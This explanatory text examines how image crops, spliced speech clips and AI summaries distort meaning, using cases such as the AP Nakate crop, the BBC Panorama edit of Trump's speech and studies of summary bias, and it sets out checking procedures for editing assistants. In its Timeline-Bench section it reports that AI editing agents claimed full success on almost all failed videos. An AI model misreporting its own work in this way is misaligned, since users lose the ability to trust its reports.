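Suppose a model scores a councillor's face at 0.81 and a protester's face, on the far side of a photograph, at 0.80, and the preview has room for only one of them. The software keeps the higher-scoring face, so if 1,000 people post the photograph, all 1,000 previews leave out the protester, although the scores are almost equal. If the software instead picked a face at random in proportion to the scores, the councillor would appear in about 503 previews (0.81 / 1.61) and the protester in about 497.

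Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the input that gives the highest value. It also affects comparisons between different photographs. If a model scores one group's faces 0.01 higher on average, and individual scores typically vary by 0.1, that group wins about 53% of pairings. If the average gap is the same but scores vary by only 0.002, the group wins nearly all of them. The winning percentage is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a model prefers one group, which may partly explain why uniform portraits gave more lopsided results than celebrity photographs.

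Random selection would even out the totals, but the same photograph would be cropped differently from one post to the next, and some crops would centre on nothing of interest. Each viewer of the councillor's photograph would still see either the councillor or a protester, but not both. Yee and colleagues also considered averaging the positions of the top points, which can put the crop in the gap between two people.

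### Fair totals and misleading pictures

The complaints about Twitter's cropping tool combined two problems. One is which people the tool cuts out across many pictures, and the other is whether a particular crop changes what viewers conclude from the picture. A tool can solve either problem without solving the other.

Whether a cropper treats groups equally is a separate question from whether its crops preserve meaning. Suppose 100 photographs each show a white person and a Black person shaking hands, and each crop has room for only one person. A cropper that keeps each group 50 times achieves perfect parity but removes the handshake from every picture. If a cropper instead always keeps the white person from 100 pairs of unrelated portraits, it need not mislead anyone about what happened in any one picture, but it treats Black people unfairly. Yee and colleagues make a related point about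 pictures of two people with different skin tones. Keeping only the darker-skinned person means something different in an article about software engineers than in one about criminals, but a parity score counts the two crops identically.

Both problems arose in a crop that a person made. In January 2020 an Associated Press photographer took a picture of five climate activists at the World Economic Forum in Davos, including Greta Thunberg of Sweden and Vanessa Nakate of Uganda. According to the Associated Press' *Photo cropping mistake leads to AP soul-searching on race*, the photographer cropped out Nakate, leaving four white women in front of mountains. The agency first said the crop gave a closer view of Thunberg and removed a distracting building behind Nakate. An editor who did not know anyone was missing sent the picture to customers worldwide, and the agency took more than a day to withdraw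 it.

The agency's photo rules allow cropping, and everything left in the frame was real, but someone who saw only the crop would probably say that no African activist was in the group, although the full photograph shows one. In *AP statement on cropped photo*, which Easton published for the agency, executive editor Sally Buzbee noted that Nakate was "the only person of color in the photo" and called the crop an "error in judgment". Even if the agency had cropped out white and Black activists equally often that year, this picture would have been just as misleading. The reasons given for the crop were also ordinary. Photographers are supposed to get closer to the subject and remove distractions, and automatic croppers learn to do the same.

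Cropping a video can also remove what someone is looking at. At the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, Joe Biden and other leaders watched parachutists land. *Video at G7 shows Biden talking to skydivers, not wandering off* (Cercone, 2024) compares the clips that circulated with longer footage. An account run by Donald Trump's campaign and the Republican National Committee posted a short clip in which Biden seemed to drift away from the group until Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, fetched him back. The New York Post then cropped that clip, which cut out a parachutist. Longer video and another camera angle show several parachutists on the grass. Biden turned to speak to them and gave a thumbs up before Meloni called him over for a photograph.

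By the next afternoon the Post's version had 4.7 million views, according to Good Morning America (2024). Its narrow frame cut out what would have explained where Biden was going, so viewers came up with their own explanation. A wider frame would have helped but would not have been enough, because people shared the earlier clip with the same claim even though it still showed a parachutist. Viewers of that clip also needed to see the other parachutists and more of the recording.

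### Experiments with filmed confessions

Framing can affect people's judgement even when everyone remains at least partly visible. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and colleagues tested this for more than two decades by showing viewers the same police interrogations filmed from different camera positions. In *Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter and Irvine (1986) showed 24 students a staged interrogation about shoplifting. Those who saw mainly the suspect thought the police had used little coercion to get the confession. Those who saw both people equally thought the coercion was moderate, and those who saw mainly the detective thought it was severe.

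In a larger experiment, reported in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, Lassiter, Geers and colleagues tested whether the effect would persist in a full trial. They recruited 205 mock jurors, 73 of them adults from Ohio communities and the rest students. The jurors watched a roughly three-hour re-enactment of the trial of Bradley Page, whose conviction for killing his girlfriend rested largely on a disputed confession. Half saw the confession from behind the detective, with the camera facing the suspect. The others saw both men in profile. Of those who saw the video focused on the suspect, 31% voted guilty, compared with 15% of those who saw both men.

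The judge also warned some jurors not to let the camera's position influence them. The warning did not reliably reduce the gap, although each instruction group had only 14 to 32 people. In separate experiments, *Further Evidence of a Robust Point-of-View Bias in Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Beers and colleagues, 2002) found that neither forewarning viewers nor letting them deliberate removed the effect. A cautionary caption may therefore not correct the impression left by a one-sided crop.

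*Evidence of the camera perspective bias in authentic videotaped interrogations* (2009) is the closest test of cropping. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues took a real police recording that showed the suspect and interrogator equally and edited it into two versions, one focused on each person. Viewers of the suspect-focused version judged the confession more voluntary and the suspect more likely to be guilty than viewers of the interrogator-focused version did.

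The experiments also suggest that the fairest view shows both parties equally. In earlier studies that Lassiter, Geers and colleagues review, people who saw this view judged the confession much as people did who had only a transcript or a sound recording. Those who saw mainly the suspect judged it more voluntary. New Zealand's police adopted the equal view, filmed from the side, after reading the early work. Viewers in these studies had to judge how much one person was pressuring another, so the results should apply best to pictures of arguments, negotiations and arrests. There is less reason to expect them to apply to portraits or landscapes.

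### What newer croppers learn

Cropping tools built since 2025 often use multimodal models, which process pictures and text together and might recognize that a person is pointing at something outside the crop. But developers mostly train and score these tools on how attractive their crops look.

*CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tested 14 cropping methods, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5, on 1,019 photographs. People then chose the version they preferred in 106,995 pairwise comparisons, with the uncropped original among the candidates. Even the best methods sometimes produced crops that people liked less than the original. The researchers used these preferences to train a model that compares each crop with the original and scores it as better or worse.

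Such a model at least has access to what the crop removed. But its training labels record only which picture people found better composed, and people could easily prefer a tidy view of four activists and some mountains. The researchers had also screened out pictures that were already well composed, or that cropping would barely improve or would make worse. This screening and a further review by experts removed about half of the photographs they started with, including many that an assistant should leave uncropped.

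Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Annotation, Continuous Preference*, come a little closer to accounting for a picture's meaning. They choose the crops their model should imitate by averaging a preference score, a composition score and the share of each detected subject that stays in the frame. Their training also penalizes crops that clip a subject or discard "meaningful contextual background information". However, the software generates examples of lost background by tightening the edges around the subject, without establishing what the background meant. It also treats the full, uncropped picture as a bad example unless human raters scored it highly.

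Other developers have different aims. *CROP* (2026) tries to match professional standards of composition. *ShotCrop³* (2026) turns pictures of people into sets of three cinematic shots. It reports that large general models struggle with "narratively-aware cropping tasks". Telling a good story with three shots is still different from representing the original event accurately.

A model may crop a picture for its own use, for example to enlarge a sign so it can read it. Research on these crops comes closer to measuring meaning, because it checks the model's answers to questions. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for correct answers gradually made its crops larger, because larger crops held more useful detail. The developers corrected this to save computing power, but the audience of a published photograph might need the extra width. *LookWise* (2026)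 describes the opposite problem. Asked what was prohibited on a street, a model correctly answered "speeding" from the full picture, but answered "slow down" after it also received a close-up of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN!"

None of these projects measures whether a crop would mislead viewers about the original. Their scores can help an assistant choose between two faithful crops, but the assistant needs a separate check for faithfulness.

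### A procedure for cropping

An assistant can make that check before it considers composition:

1. List what the full picture contains: people, readable text, objects that people hold, gestures, and whatever each person is looking at. Include small things near the edges.
2. Write down how these things relate. "The councillor faces the protesters" is a relation, and so is "five activists pose together".
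3. For each proposed crop, look for relations that it breaks by keeping one side and removing the other. Biden without the parachutists is a broken relation, and so is a group with one member missing.
4. Ask what an ordinary viewer would conclude from the crop beside its actual headline and caption. If the answer is something that the full picture does not support, reject the crop.
5. Move or widen the frame to restore what is missing. If the required shape makes that impossible, pad the picture with blank space or offer the user several crops.

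The first step should include objects in people's hands, such as weapons, which a list of faces would leave out. For example, *Dissecting Image Crops* (Van Hoorick and Vondrick, 2021) reproduces a photograph from which a news network had cropped out a large stick that a protester was holding.

Moving the crop frame is often enough to preserve a picture's meaning. Suppose the councillor's photograph is 1,600 pixels wide and 900 high, and the editor needs a square. The councillor's face is 350 pixels from the left edge, and the front row of protesters stands between 1,000 and 1,100. A saliency cropper that picks the councillor's face will keep columns 0 to 900 and lose every protester. A square from 225 to 1,125 keeps both sides of the confrontation, but it places the councillor near the left edge, and a model trained on composition might give the picture a lower score for that.

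If the protesters stood at 1,400, no full-height square crop could include both them and the councillor. Padding the photograph with blank bands above and below would keep all of it, but everything in it would appear at about 56% of its size in a square crop. That is tolerable for a crowd, but small lettering on a sign may become unreadable. Very long or thin pictures shrink the most.

An assistant that offers several crops leaves the decision to someone who knows where the picture will appear. Yee and colleagues suggest letting users choose among the top few salient points or set the centre themselves, and asking for confirmation when the top points are far apart. Answering each request takes time, so an assistant that prepares hundreds of thumbnails should ask only about those where it finds a broken relation. It should show the full photograph next to the options and name what each one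 leaves out, because the Associated Press editor would not have learned from three crops without Nakate that she had been there.

In some pictures the assistant receives, a person is looking at something outside the frame. The assistant can then record that this thing is unknown, search for a wider version of the picture, and avoid a caption such as "stares into space".

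## Cutting and joining recorded speech and video

An editor can make someone appear to say something they didn't say by removing or rearranging parts of a recording, without changing the words that remain. In 2024, the BBC broadcast such an edit of a speech by Donald Trump.

### The Panorama edit

On 28 October 2024, a week before the US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed 12 seconds of the speech Trump gave on 6 January 2021, shortly before his supporters attacked the Capitol. Viewers heard "We're going to walk down to the Capitol and I'll be there with you", then "And we fight. We fight like hell" and a warning that they would lose their country if they didn't.

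Trump never said this as one continuous statement. His *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), which began the lawsuit against the BBC, gives the position of each passage in the almost 71-minute speech.

| Time in the speech | Trump's words | In the programme |
|---|---|---|
| From 14:52 | "we're going to walk down and I'll be there with you" | Last six words used, in second place |
| Moments later | "we're going to walk down to the Capitol" | Used, in first place |
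| Straight after | "we're going to cheer on our brave senators" | Left out |
| 15:48 | "peacefully and patriotically make your voices heard" | Left out |
| 69:30 | "we fight like hell" | Used, in third place |

By these times, the two sections began 54 minutes and 38 seconds apart. In the speech, the line about fighting followed a complaint that something was "really wrong" with the election result. The programme put it straight after the line about walking to the Capitol, so viewers would naturally assume that the crowd was meant to fight there. The programme then showed pictures of the attack, according to the BBC's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026).

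The edit also swapped two phrases. In the original speech, Trump promised to be there before he mentioned the Capitol. The swap probably did little harm by itself, because he was talking about the same walk throughout and viewers of either version would understand that he had promised to join it.

A faithful clip could still have made the speech sound forceful. Just after the line about cheering, Trump told the crowd that "you'll never take back our country with weakness", as quoted in KTVU's *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit* (2026). A week after the speech, the House of Representatives impeached him for "incitement of insurrection", according to The Columbian's *Transcript of Trump's speech at rally before U.S. Capitol riot*, and the Senate later acquitted him. People who have heard the whole speech still disagree about whether it encouraged the attack. The programme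 gave its viewers a sentence Trump hadn't spoken, which settled the question for them.

### The apology and the lawsuit

The edit became a scandal in November 2025, when the Daily Telegraph published a leaked memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards. Ball reports in *Michael Prescott himself doctored Trump quote in his anti-BBC report* that Prescott altered Trump's words in the memo too, making them seem more benign.

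The BBC's director general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November. The next day the BBC's chair, Samir Shah, apologized for an "error of judgement" in a letter to a parliamentary committee, which also mentions more than 500 complaints (BBC News, *BBC chair's letter to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee in full*). The BBC issued a retraction on 13 November, quoted in Melley (2025), *BBC apologizes to Trump over misleading edit*. It accepted that it had unintentionally seemed to show "a single continuous section of the speech", which gave the mistaken impression that Trump had directly called for violence. The BBC apologized to Trump but denied defaming him.

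Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz of the federal court in southern Florida refused to dismiss the defamation claim but threw out a second claim under a Florida law on unfair business practices. ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) reports that Kuntz did not rule on the merits.

The BBC had argued that it was only condensing a 70-minute speech. *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition* (Sanders, 2026) quotes Kuntz's reply: "This was not trimming around the edges but creating something different". Kuntz thought the distance between the two statements made it plausible that the BBC knew, or should have known, that the result was untrue. Trump still has to prove actual malice, as Jeffrey Masson had to. The BBC denies malice and argues that a Florida court has no authority over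 a programme it never aired in the United States. It also says Trump's reputation can't have suffered much, since he won the election a week later.

The trial is due to start on 3 May 2027. Trump has not yet given evidence under oath. Reed (2026) reports in *Judge rebukes Trump lawyers for deposition caveat in BBC lawsuit* that Kuntz has told him to do so by 22 January if the case is to continue. The lawyers are due in court on 15 December to agree on a date.

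At a hearing in July 2026, Trump's lawyer argued that only the words Trump spoke and the words the BBC broadcast mattered, while the BBC wanted to ask how supporters had understood the speech. According to KTVU, the magistrate judge allowed the BBC to explore those impressions but not to relitigate the riot. An editor judging whether a cut is faithful needs to compare both the words and how people understand them, because comparing the words shows only that the broadcast sentence wasn't in the speech, not whether it changed the meaning.

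People at an outside production company made this edit. Trump told reporters in March 2026 that the clip was "AI-generated", which Sanders reports is false. But an editing assistant could easily make the same splice. If a user asked for 12 seconds of Trump sending the crowd to the Capitol, a program searching the transcript might well pick these lines, because "and we fight" reads smoothly after "I'll be there with you". If the program copied the lines without their timestamps, the text wouldn't show that they were spoken 54 minutes apart.

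But software can also help catch the problem. An assistant has to store the start and end times of every piece it uses, so it can calculate how far apart the pieces were in the original recording. If joined pieces sound like one sentence, a long gap between them is a good reason to check the edit again. It doesn't prove distortion, because a speaker may make the same point twice in an hour.

### The Harris interview

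CBS faced a similar accusation over its *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris in October 2024, but the facts were quite different. The interviewer, Bill Whitaker, suggested that Israel's prime minister was not listening to the United States. A preview on another CBS programme showed Harris giving a roundabout reply about how American advocacy had influenced Israel's actions. The *60 Minutes* broadcast the next day showed her answering the same question with a more concise sentence about the need for the war to end.

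Trump sued, alleging that CBS had edited the interview to make Harris sound better. CBS denied misleading anyone and described the two clips as "Same question. Same answer. But a different portion of the response." The unedited footage, released in February 2025, supported that description, since Harris had spoken the two sentences within seconds of each other. In July 2025, CBS's parent company, Paramount, agreed to pay $16 million to settle. Paramount needed the Trump administration's approval for a merger at the time, as Melley notes, so the payment is poor evidence of whether the cut misled viewers. No court decided that question.

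The cut seems faithful to Harris's position. Someone who saw only *60 Minutes* would hear something she actually said about the war in reply to the question she was asked. Whether the cut was faithful to how she answered is more debatable, since viewers could have thought her more concise than she was. An editor could reasonably object to it for that reason without equating it with the *Panorama* splice, which created a statement nobody had made.

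The complaint arose because viewers could compare two clips of one answer. An assistant that makes several clips from the same interview should compare them too and tell the user where they give different impressions.

### How cuts change what people say

English speakers often put a condition last. When a councillor says "I will vote to close the clinic if ...", the words before "if" already form a complete sentence, so a clip can stop there and seem finished. A listener might notice that the councillor's voice hasn't fallen as it normally would at the end of a statement, but a transcript won't show this.

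The condition may also come from someone else. Suppose the reporter asks, "If the county paid, would you close the clinic?" and the councillor says, "Yes, I would close it." A clip of the answer alone drops the condition, although it includes every word the councillor said. In *Price v. Stossel*, the clip left out the earlier part where the preacher introduced an imaginary rich man.

Joins are easier to hide than most viewers realize. When an editor removes the middle of a filmed answer, the speaker's head usually jumps to a new position, which is called a jump cut. Editors cover the jump by switching to another camera or showing something else, such as the crowd, while the sound continues. In a sound recording, a very short fade and some matching background noise are often enough to hide the join. These ordinary techniques are harmless when they hide the removal of a cough, but they can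 mislead the audience when the words on either side of the join belong to different thoughts.

An editor can make a join obvious with a flash of white or a narrator saying "later in the speech". Either would have shown viewers that *Panorama* was not playing one continuous passage. But many would probably still have mistakenly thought that "fight" referred to the Capitol, since nothing else in the 12 seconds suggested another meaning.

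Changing the order of events can suggest a false cause. If protesters shout at the councillor after a meeting, but the video shows the shouting first, viewers will think that the protesters drove the councillor out. Prescott's memo made a similar complaint about *Panorama*. According to IBTimes UK's *BBC's Trump Trap*, the memo alleged that the marchers shown after Trump's speech were filmed before it, so his words seemed to have prompted the march. Plenty of reordering is harmless, such as showing the finished cake at the start of a cookery programme. An assistant should check the order whenever one event could seem to cause or answer another.

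Short answers are the easiest to misuse, because they take most of their meaning from the question. Suppose the reporter asks why the town library is shutting, and the councillor says, "We have no choice." If an editor puts that reply after a question about the clinic, the councillor seems to be defending its closure. The effect is the same if a narrator introduces the reply with "On the clinic, the councillor was blunt." Editing can also make silence look like an answer, as it did in Katie Couric's documentary.

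### Faces and reaction shots

A reaction shot shows someone listening or watching. Viewers assume the person is responding to what came just before the shot, but the editor may have taken it from another part of the recording. News crews sometimes film an interviewer nodding after the guest has left, so that the footage can be used to cover cuts in the interview.

Film-makers have long believed that neighbouring pictures also change the emotion people see in a face. By the usual account, the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov demonstrated this around 1920 by placing the same expressionless close-up of the actor Ivan Mosjoukine next to pictures of a bowl of soup, a body in a coffin and, in one version of the story, a child at play. Audiences supposedly admired how well Mosjoukine conveyed hunger, grief and affection. However, the film is lost, and accounts disagree about which pictures Kuleshov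 used. No proper record survives of how many people watched or what they said.

Later experiments had mixed results. Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley re-created the sequences in 1992 and did not find the effect. Dean Mobbs and colleagues reported in 2006 that people judged the same faces differently after positive and negative film clips. In 2016 Daniel Barratt and colleagues showed 36 people 24 sequences that combined neutral faces with scenes meant to suggest emotions such as sadness, hunger or fear. Viewers tended to choose the emotion that matched the scene more often than the alternatives. The effect therefore seems to be real, but far less dependable than in the legend.

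These experiments used neutral faces, which are common in footage of people listening. Suppose a protester describes a sick relative, and the video then cuts to the councillor looking blank. Some viewers may see indifference. If the councillor was waiting for a microphone test when the shot was filmed, real footage has created a false impression. An assistant can avoid this by using a reaction shot only if it was filmed at the moment it appears to show. If it has no such shot, it can use a neutral view of the room or leave the jump cut visible.

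### Agents that edit from transcripts and stills

*Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) tested how well AI agents can turn raw footage into a finished video. It gave 56 editing jobs to 16 agents, each consisting of a model and the software that lets it use tools. One job was to make a one-minute commercial from about four hours of interview-driven footage.

To pass, a video had to meet the technical requirements, avoid gross faults such as long silences and follow the explicit instructions. It also had to match a professional editor's version in quality, as scored by a panel of AI judges. The researchers had calibrated the panel on 2,582 comparisons made by 43 human editors.

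The best agent, GPT-6 Astra given 1,909 words of general editing advice, passed 15 of the 56 jobs (26.8%). The average was 14.0%. Each agent tried each job only once, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and the leading agents are too close to rank.

These scores don't measure how faithfully the agents edited. Of the 771 unsuccessful attempts, 562 failed only the quality test, usually by a small margin. Human editors who preferred the professional version mostly praised its polish, choice of shots or graphics. A dull video can be accurate, and an agent that improved the pacing of its videos could score much higher while still cutting out the conditions speakers attach to their statements.

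The way the agents worked is more worrying for faithfulness, because they viewed footage mainly as still frames and relied on transcripts and loudness measurements for the sound. Transcripts can hide hesitation and irony. A written "Yes" looks the same whether the speaker answered at once or after four seconds of visible discomfort. Stills taken one second apart can miss a quick shake of the head, and a single frame of a smile may not show whether it was warm or sarcastic.

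An agent that can't hear hesitation may also remove it by accident. It detects a four-second pause only as a stretch of low volume with no words, which is what it would look for if told to tighten a clip. Better tools could reduce this problem. One of the three AI judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, watched the finished videos with sound, so at least some current models can take in more than a transcript.

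Most of the agents checked their finished videos, but mainly for technical defects. Only 5.5% of the problems they reported concerned pacing, story or choice of shots, compared with 66% of the human editors' notes. Agents ended 93% of attempts by claiming full success. They made the same claim about 95.5% of the videos that failed a test, so a user learns almost nothing from being told that an edit is finished and correct.

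Gupta and colleagues describe no kind of test that checks whether a cut preserves a speaker's position. Of the 180 tests of explicit instructions, 153 used code to check facts such as whether a required line was spoken or the clips came in the right order. The other 27 used AI judges to check visible content. If the instructions required the line "I will vote to close the clinic", the shortened clip would pass. A test could catch the missing condition only if the instructions required the condition too.

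The quality test doesn't address this gap because the judges never saw the raw footage. The AI panel scored each finished video separately, and the human editors compared it with the professional version. Someone who sees only finished videos can't know that the councillor went on to say "if".

### Serving a message or the footage

Professional editors given the same footage often choose different parts of it. In *MEDit-Bench*, Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice depends on what the editor wants to say. They took 60 videos, 7 to 18 minutes long, and wrote three messages for each, such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". Three professional editors independently cut the video to between one and three minutes to convey each message, which produced 540 edits.

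The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 0 if two edits share no footage and 1 if they use exactly the same footage. Different editors working from the same message averaged 0.42, the score two editors would get if each kept 100 seconds and had 42 of those seconds in common. When the same editor cut the same video for different messages, the average was 0.15.

A score of 0.15 means that changing the message left roughly as much overlap as picking the footage at random, assuming the edits averaged around two minutes. The videos averaged 13 minutes and 44 seconds, or 824 seconds, and two sets of 120 seconds picked at random from a video of that length would overlap by about 15% (120 / 824).

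Choosing footage to fit a message is no problem in a cartoon about a rabbit, because the editor is telling a story, but in a news interview it can misrepresent the speaker. If the message is "Councillor determined to close clinic", the clip that stops at "clinic" conveys it better than the full answer does. An assistant that searches for the footage that best fits a message may never check whether the whole recording supports it. It should first find out the councillor's position, and tell the user if the message contradicts it.

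Ogata and colleagues did not set out to test this. They told their editors to ignore the sound and let them reorder shots freely, so speech in the videos did not affect the results. Their scores also can't distinguish a faithful edit from a misleading one, because two edits with no footage in common may both be accurate.

An edit can also score high and still change the meaning. Suppose a 90-second report includes the councillor's promise and its condition, "if the county pays for a new one." Those words take about three seconds at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. If an assistant leaves them out, the promise becomes unconditional, but the two versions still have an F1 score of about 0.98, far above the 0.42 that professional editors achieved with each other.

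### A procedure for cutting

An assistant can reduce these risks by working in this order:

1. Transcribe the whole recording, with times, speakers' names and pauses. Listen for places where the tone contradicts the words, and mark them. If the assistant can't process sound, it should tell the user so.
2. Find everything the speaker says on the subject, including corrections made later. Write the position in one sentence, with its conditions.
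3. Choose the passages. Start early enough to include whatever "yes", "it" or "they" refers to, and continue until the thought is complete.
4. At each join, note the length of the gap and any change of order. Read the joined words as a stranger would. If they make a claim that the speaker didn't make, restore the missing words or use the passages separately, each with its own introduction.
5. Check that each reaction shot comes from the moment it appears to show.
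6. Play the finished clip with the sound on, write down the position it conveys, and compare this with the sentence from step 2.

Suppose the councillor's interview lasts 12 minutes and an editor asks for a clip of up to 20 seconds about the clinic. At 2:10 the reporter asks, "Will you vote to close the clinic?" The councillor hesitates for four seconds and then gives the two-sentence answer. The exchange about the library, which includes "We have no choice", comes at 8:40. The editor also supplies footage of protesters booing the day before the interview.

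An assistant looking for a punchy clip might produce an 11-second cut that shows the reporter's question, then the words "I will vote to close the clinic. We have no choice", and then the protesters booing. The clip is clear and dramatic, and it contains only genuine footage.

An assistant following the procedure would write down the councillor's position as "The councillor will vote for closure only if the county pays for a new clinic." The draft cuts that condition. It also joins two remarks made more than six minutes apart, and the second was about the library. The protesters were booing the day before the interview, so they can't have been reacting to it.

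A better clip would run from the reporter's question to the end of the councillor's answer. The question takes about three seconds, the pause four and the 23-word answer nine, or 16 seconds in total. That fits within the limit, so the pause, which may interest voters, can stay. The protesters can appear elsewhere in the report, with a caption giving the day.

If the editor had only ten seconds, the assistant could shorten the pause and stop after "if the county pays for a new one". Most viewers would guess the omitted second sentence, but the assistant should mention that it has trimmed the hesitation. With only five seconds, the first sentence alone wouldn't fit at its natural speed, so the assistant could suggest having a presenter say, "The councillor's vote depends on the county," over a silent shot of the interview.

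## Summarizing documents, news and recordings

A model that writes a summary in new words can add a protester who isn't in the source, as well as leave one out. It can also credit a remark to the wrong person or turn a cautious finding into a firm one.

### Six kinds of error

Suppose a local newspaper prints this report:

> In a three-month trial of online booking, the average wait at the town clinic fell from 40 minutes to 30. The clinic's manager said fewer patients had come in during the trial, so the booking system might not be the reason. A patients' group said older people had struggled with the website.

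Each summary below illustrates a different error.

| Error | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | States something that the source rules out | "Waits grew longer during the trial." |
| Unsupported addition | Adds a claim that the source neither makes nor rules out | "The clinic plans to keep online booking." |
| Omission | Leaves out something that readers need to understand the rest correctly | "The average wait fell by ten minutes after the clinic introduced online booking." |
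| Overgeneralization | Extends a claim to more people, places or times | "Online booking shortens waits at clinics." |
| Misattribution | Gives a claim to the wrong person or organization | "The clinic's manager said older people had struggled with the website." |
| Framing shift | Changes the tone or emphasis | "Older people struggled with the clinic's new website, a patients' group said. Waits fell slightly." |

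Dropping the patients' group would be ordinary loss, but dropping the manager's doubt is an omission in this sense because readers who don't know about it will probably credit the booking system with the shorter waits. In the last example, the word "slightly" plays down a fall of a quarter, and the complaint comes first.

One sentence can contain several errors. "Online booking shortens waits at clinics" extends the result to all clinics and omits the manager's doubt. Naming the errors separately still helps, because they need different repairs. An editor can delete an unsupported addition, but repairing an omission takes more words.

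### Accurate sentences that mislead together

A summary can mislead readers even when each of its sentences is accurate. For example, a summary might say, "The average wait at the clinic fell from 40 minutes to 30. The clinic had just introduced online booking." Most readers would conclude that online booking shortened the waits, although the clinic's manager had warned that it might not have. Many automatic checkers would miss this problem because they compare one sentence at a time with the source.

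If the source makes both sentences true, it also makes true anything that necessarily follows from them. But readers also draw conclusions that are only likely, and these can stop being likely once they learn more. Someone who knows only that waits fell after the clinic changed its booking system can reasonably suspect that the change helped, but has much less reason to after learning that fewer patients came in. By leaving out the drop in patients, the summary let readers draw the wrong conclusion. To catch this, someone has to compare what the whole summary suggests with the source.

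### Scientific findings without their limits

Scientists usually limit their claims by stating who took part in a study, for how long and under what conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often AI summaries drop these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarized abstracts, the short overviews at the start of research papers, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

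The researchers called a conclusion "generalized" if it described a whole category of people instead of a specific or counted group, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its source.

According to the conclusion of one abstract, either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

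Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained generalized conclusions. The table shows how many summaries did when the researchers only asked for a summary, and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee could only speculate why. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

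Summaries can avoid this error. Experts had summarized the full medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a publication for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

These figures probably overstate how often readers would be misled, because some of the changes were mild. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. A model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, which Peters and Chin-Yee counted as a generalization because it changed the past tense to the present. They accept that broader claims are sometimes justified. They measured whether a summary went further than its source and did not measure what readers concluded from it.

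Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. But current assistants may still have the problem, since the newer of the ten mostly did worse than the older ones.

### Changes of tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, looked for framing shifts in summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. A model labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then calculated:

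> framing-change rate = summaries whose label differs from the source's / all summaries

On average, the tone label changed in 21.86% of summaries across four models, all small or old by current standards. Complete reversals were rare. In the interviews, the tone mostly moved between negative and neutral, and no model turned more than 0.7% of them from negative to positive. A few words can change the label of a text near the boundary between two tones, so a changed label does not necessarily mean that the summary misled anyone.

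The researchers also found that summaries tended to follow the beginning of a source more closely than the middle. If a review opens with praise and reaches the fault later, its summary may miss the fault. One remedy they tried was summarizing the beginning, middle and end separately, giving each about a third of the summary. An assistant that does this still has to compare the parts, because a speaker may correct an early statement near the end.

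In another experiment from the same project, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. People who read summaries of positive reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals.

The changes in tone don't easily explain this result, because the most common shift in the Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral, which should make a product less attractive. Perhaps the summaries cut digressions and small complaints from favourable reviews, leaving a clearer recommendation. A careful summary by a person might have had the same effect, but the experiment compared AI summaries only with the full reviews. It also recorded what people said they would buy rather than their actual purchases.

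There is firmer evidence that the slant of a summary affects opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved toward the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Support for related policies changed reliably only after summaries that stressed harms.

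### The same care record for a man and a woman

A summary's framing can also depend on whom the source describes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's records and made a version of each with the person's gender changed. For example, a Mrs Smith who could not move around her flat unaided became a Mr Smith with the same difficulty. Since only gender differed, any consistent difference between the summaries of the two versions had to come from the summarizing model.

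Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Summaries by Google's Gemma focused more on men's physical and mental health, described it more directly, and played down women's needs more often. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* gives an example in which Gemma kept objective language about a man's cognitive decline and fracture risk, but referred to emotional sensitivity and anxiety when summarizing the same record for a woman. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure.

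Gemma's summaries were also more negative about men. The milder wording about women could put them at a disadvantage, because councils allocate care according to need and a blunt account of someone's illnesses may help them get it. Rickman measured the wording of the summaries, not the care that people received, so how much this would matter in practice is unknown.

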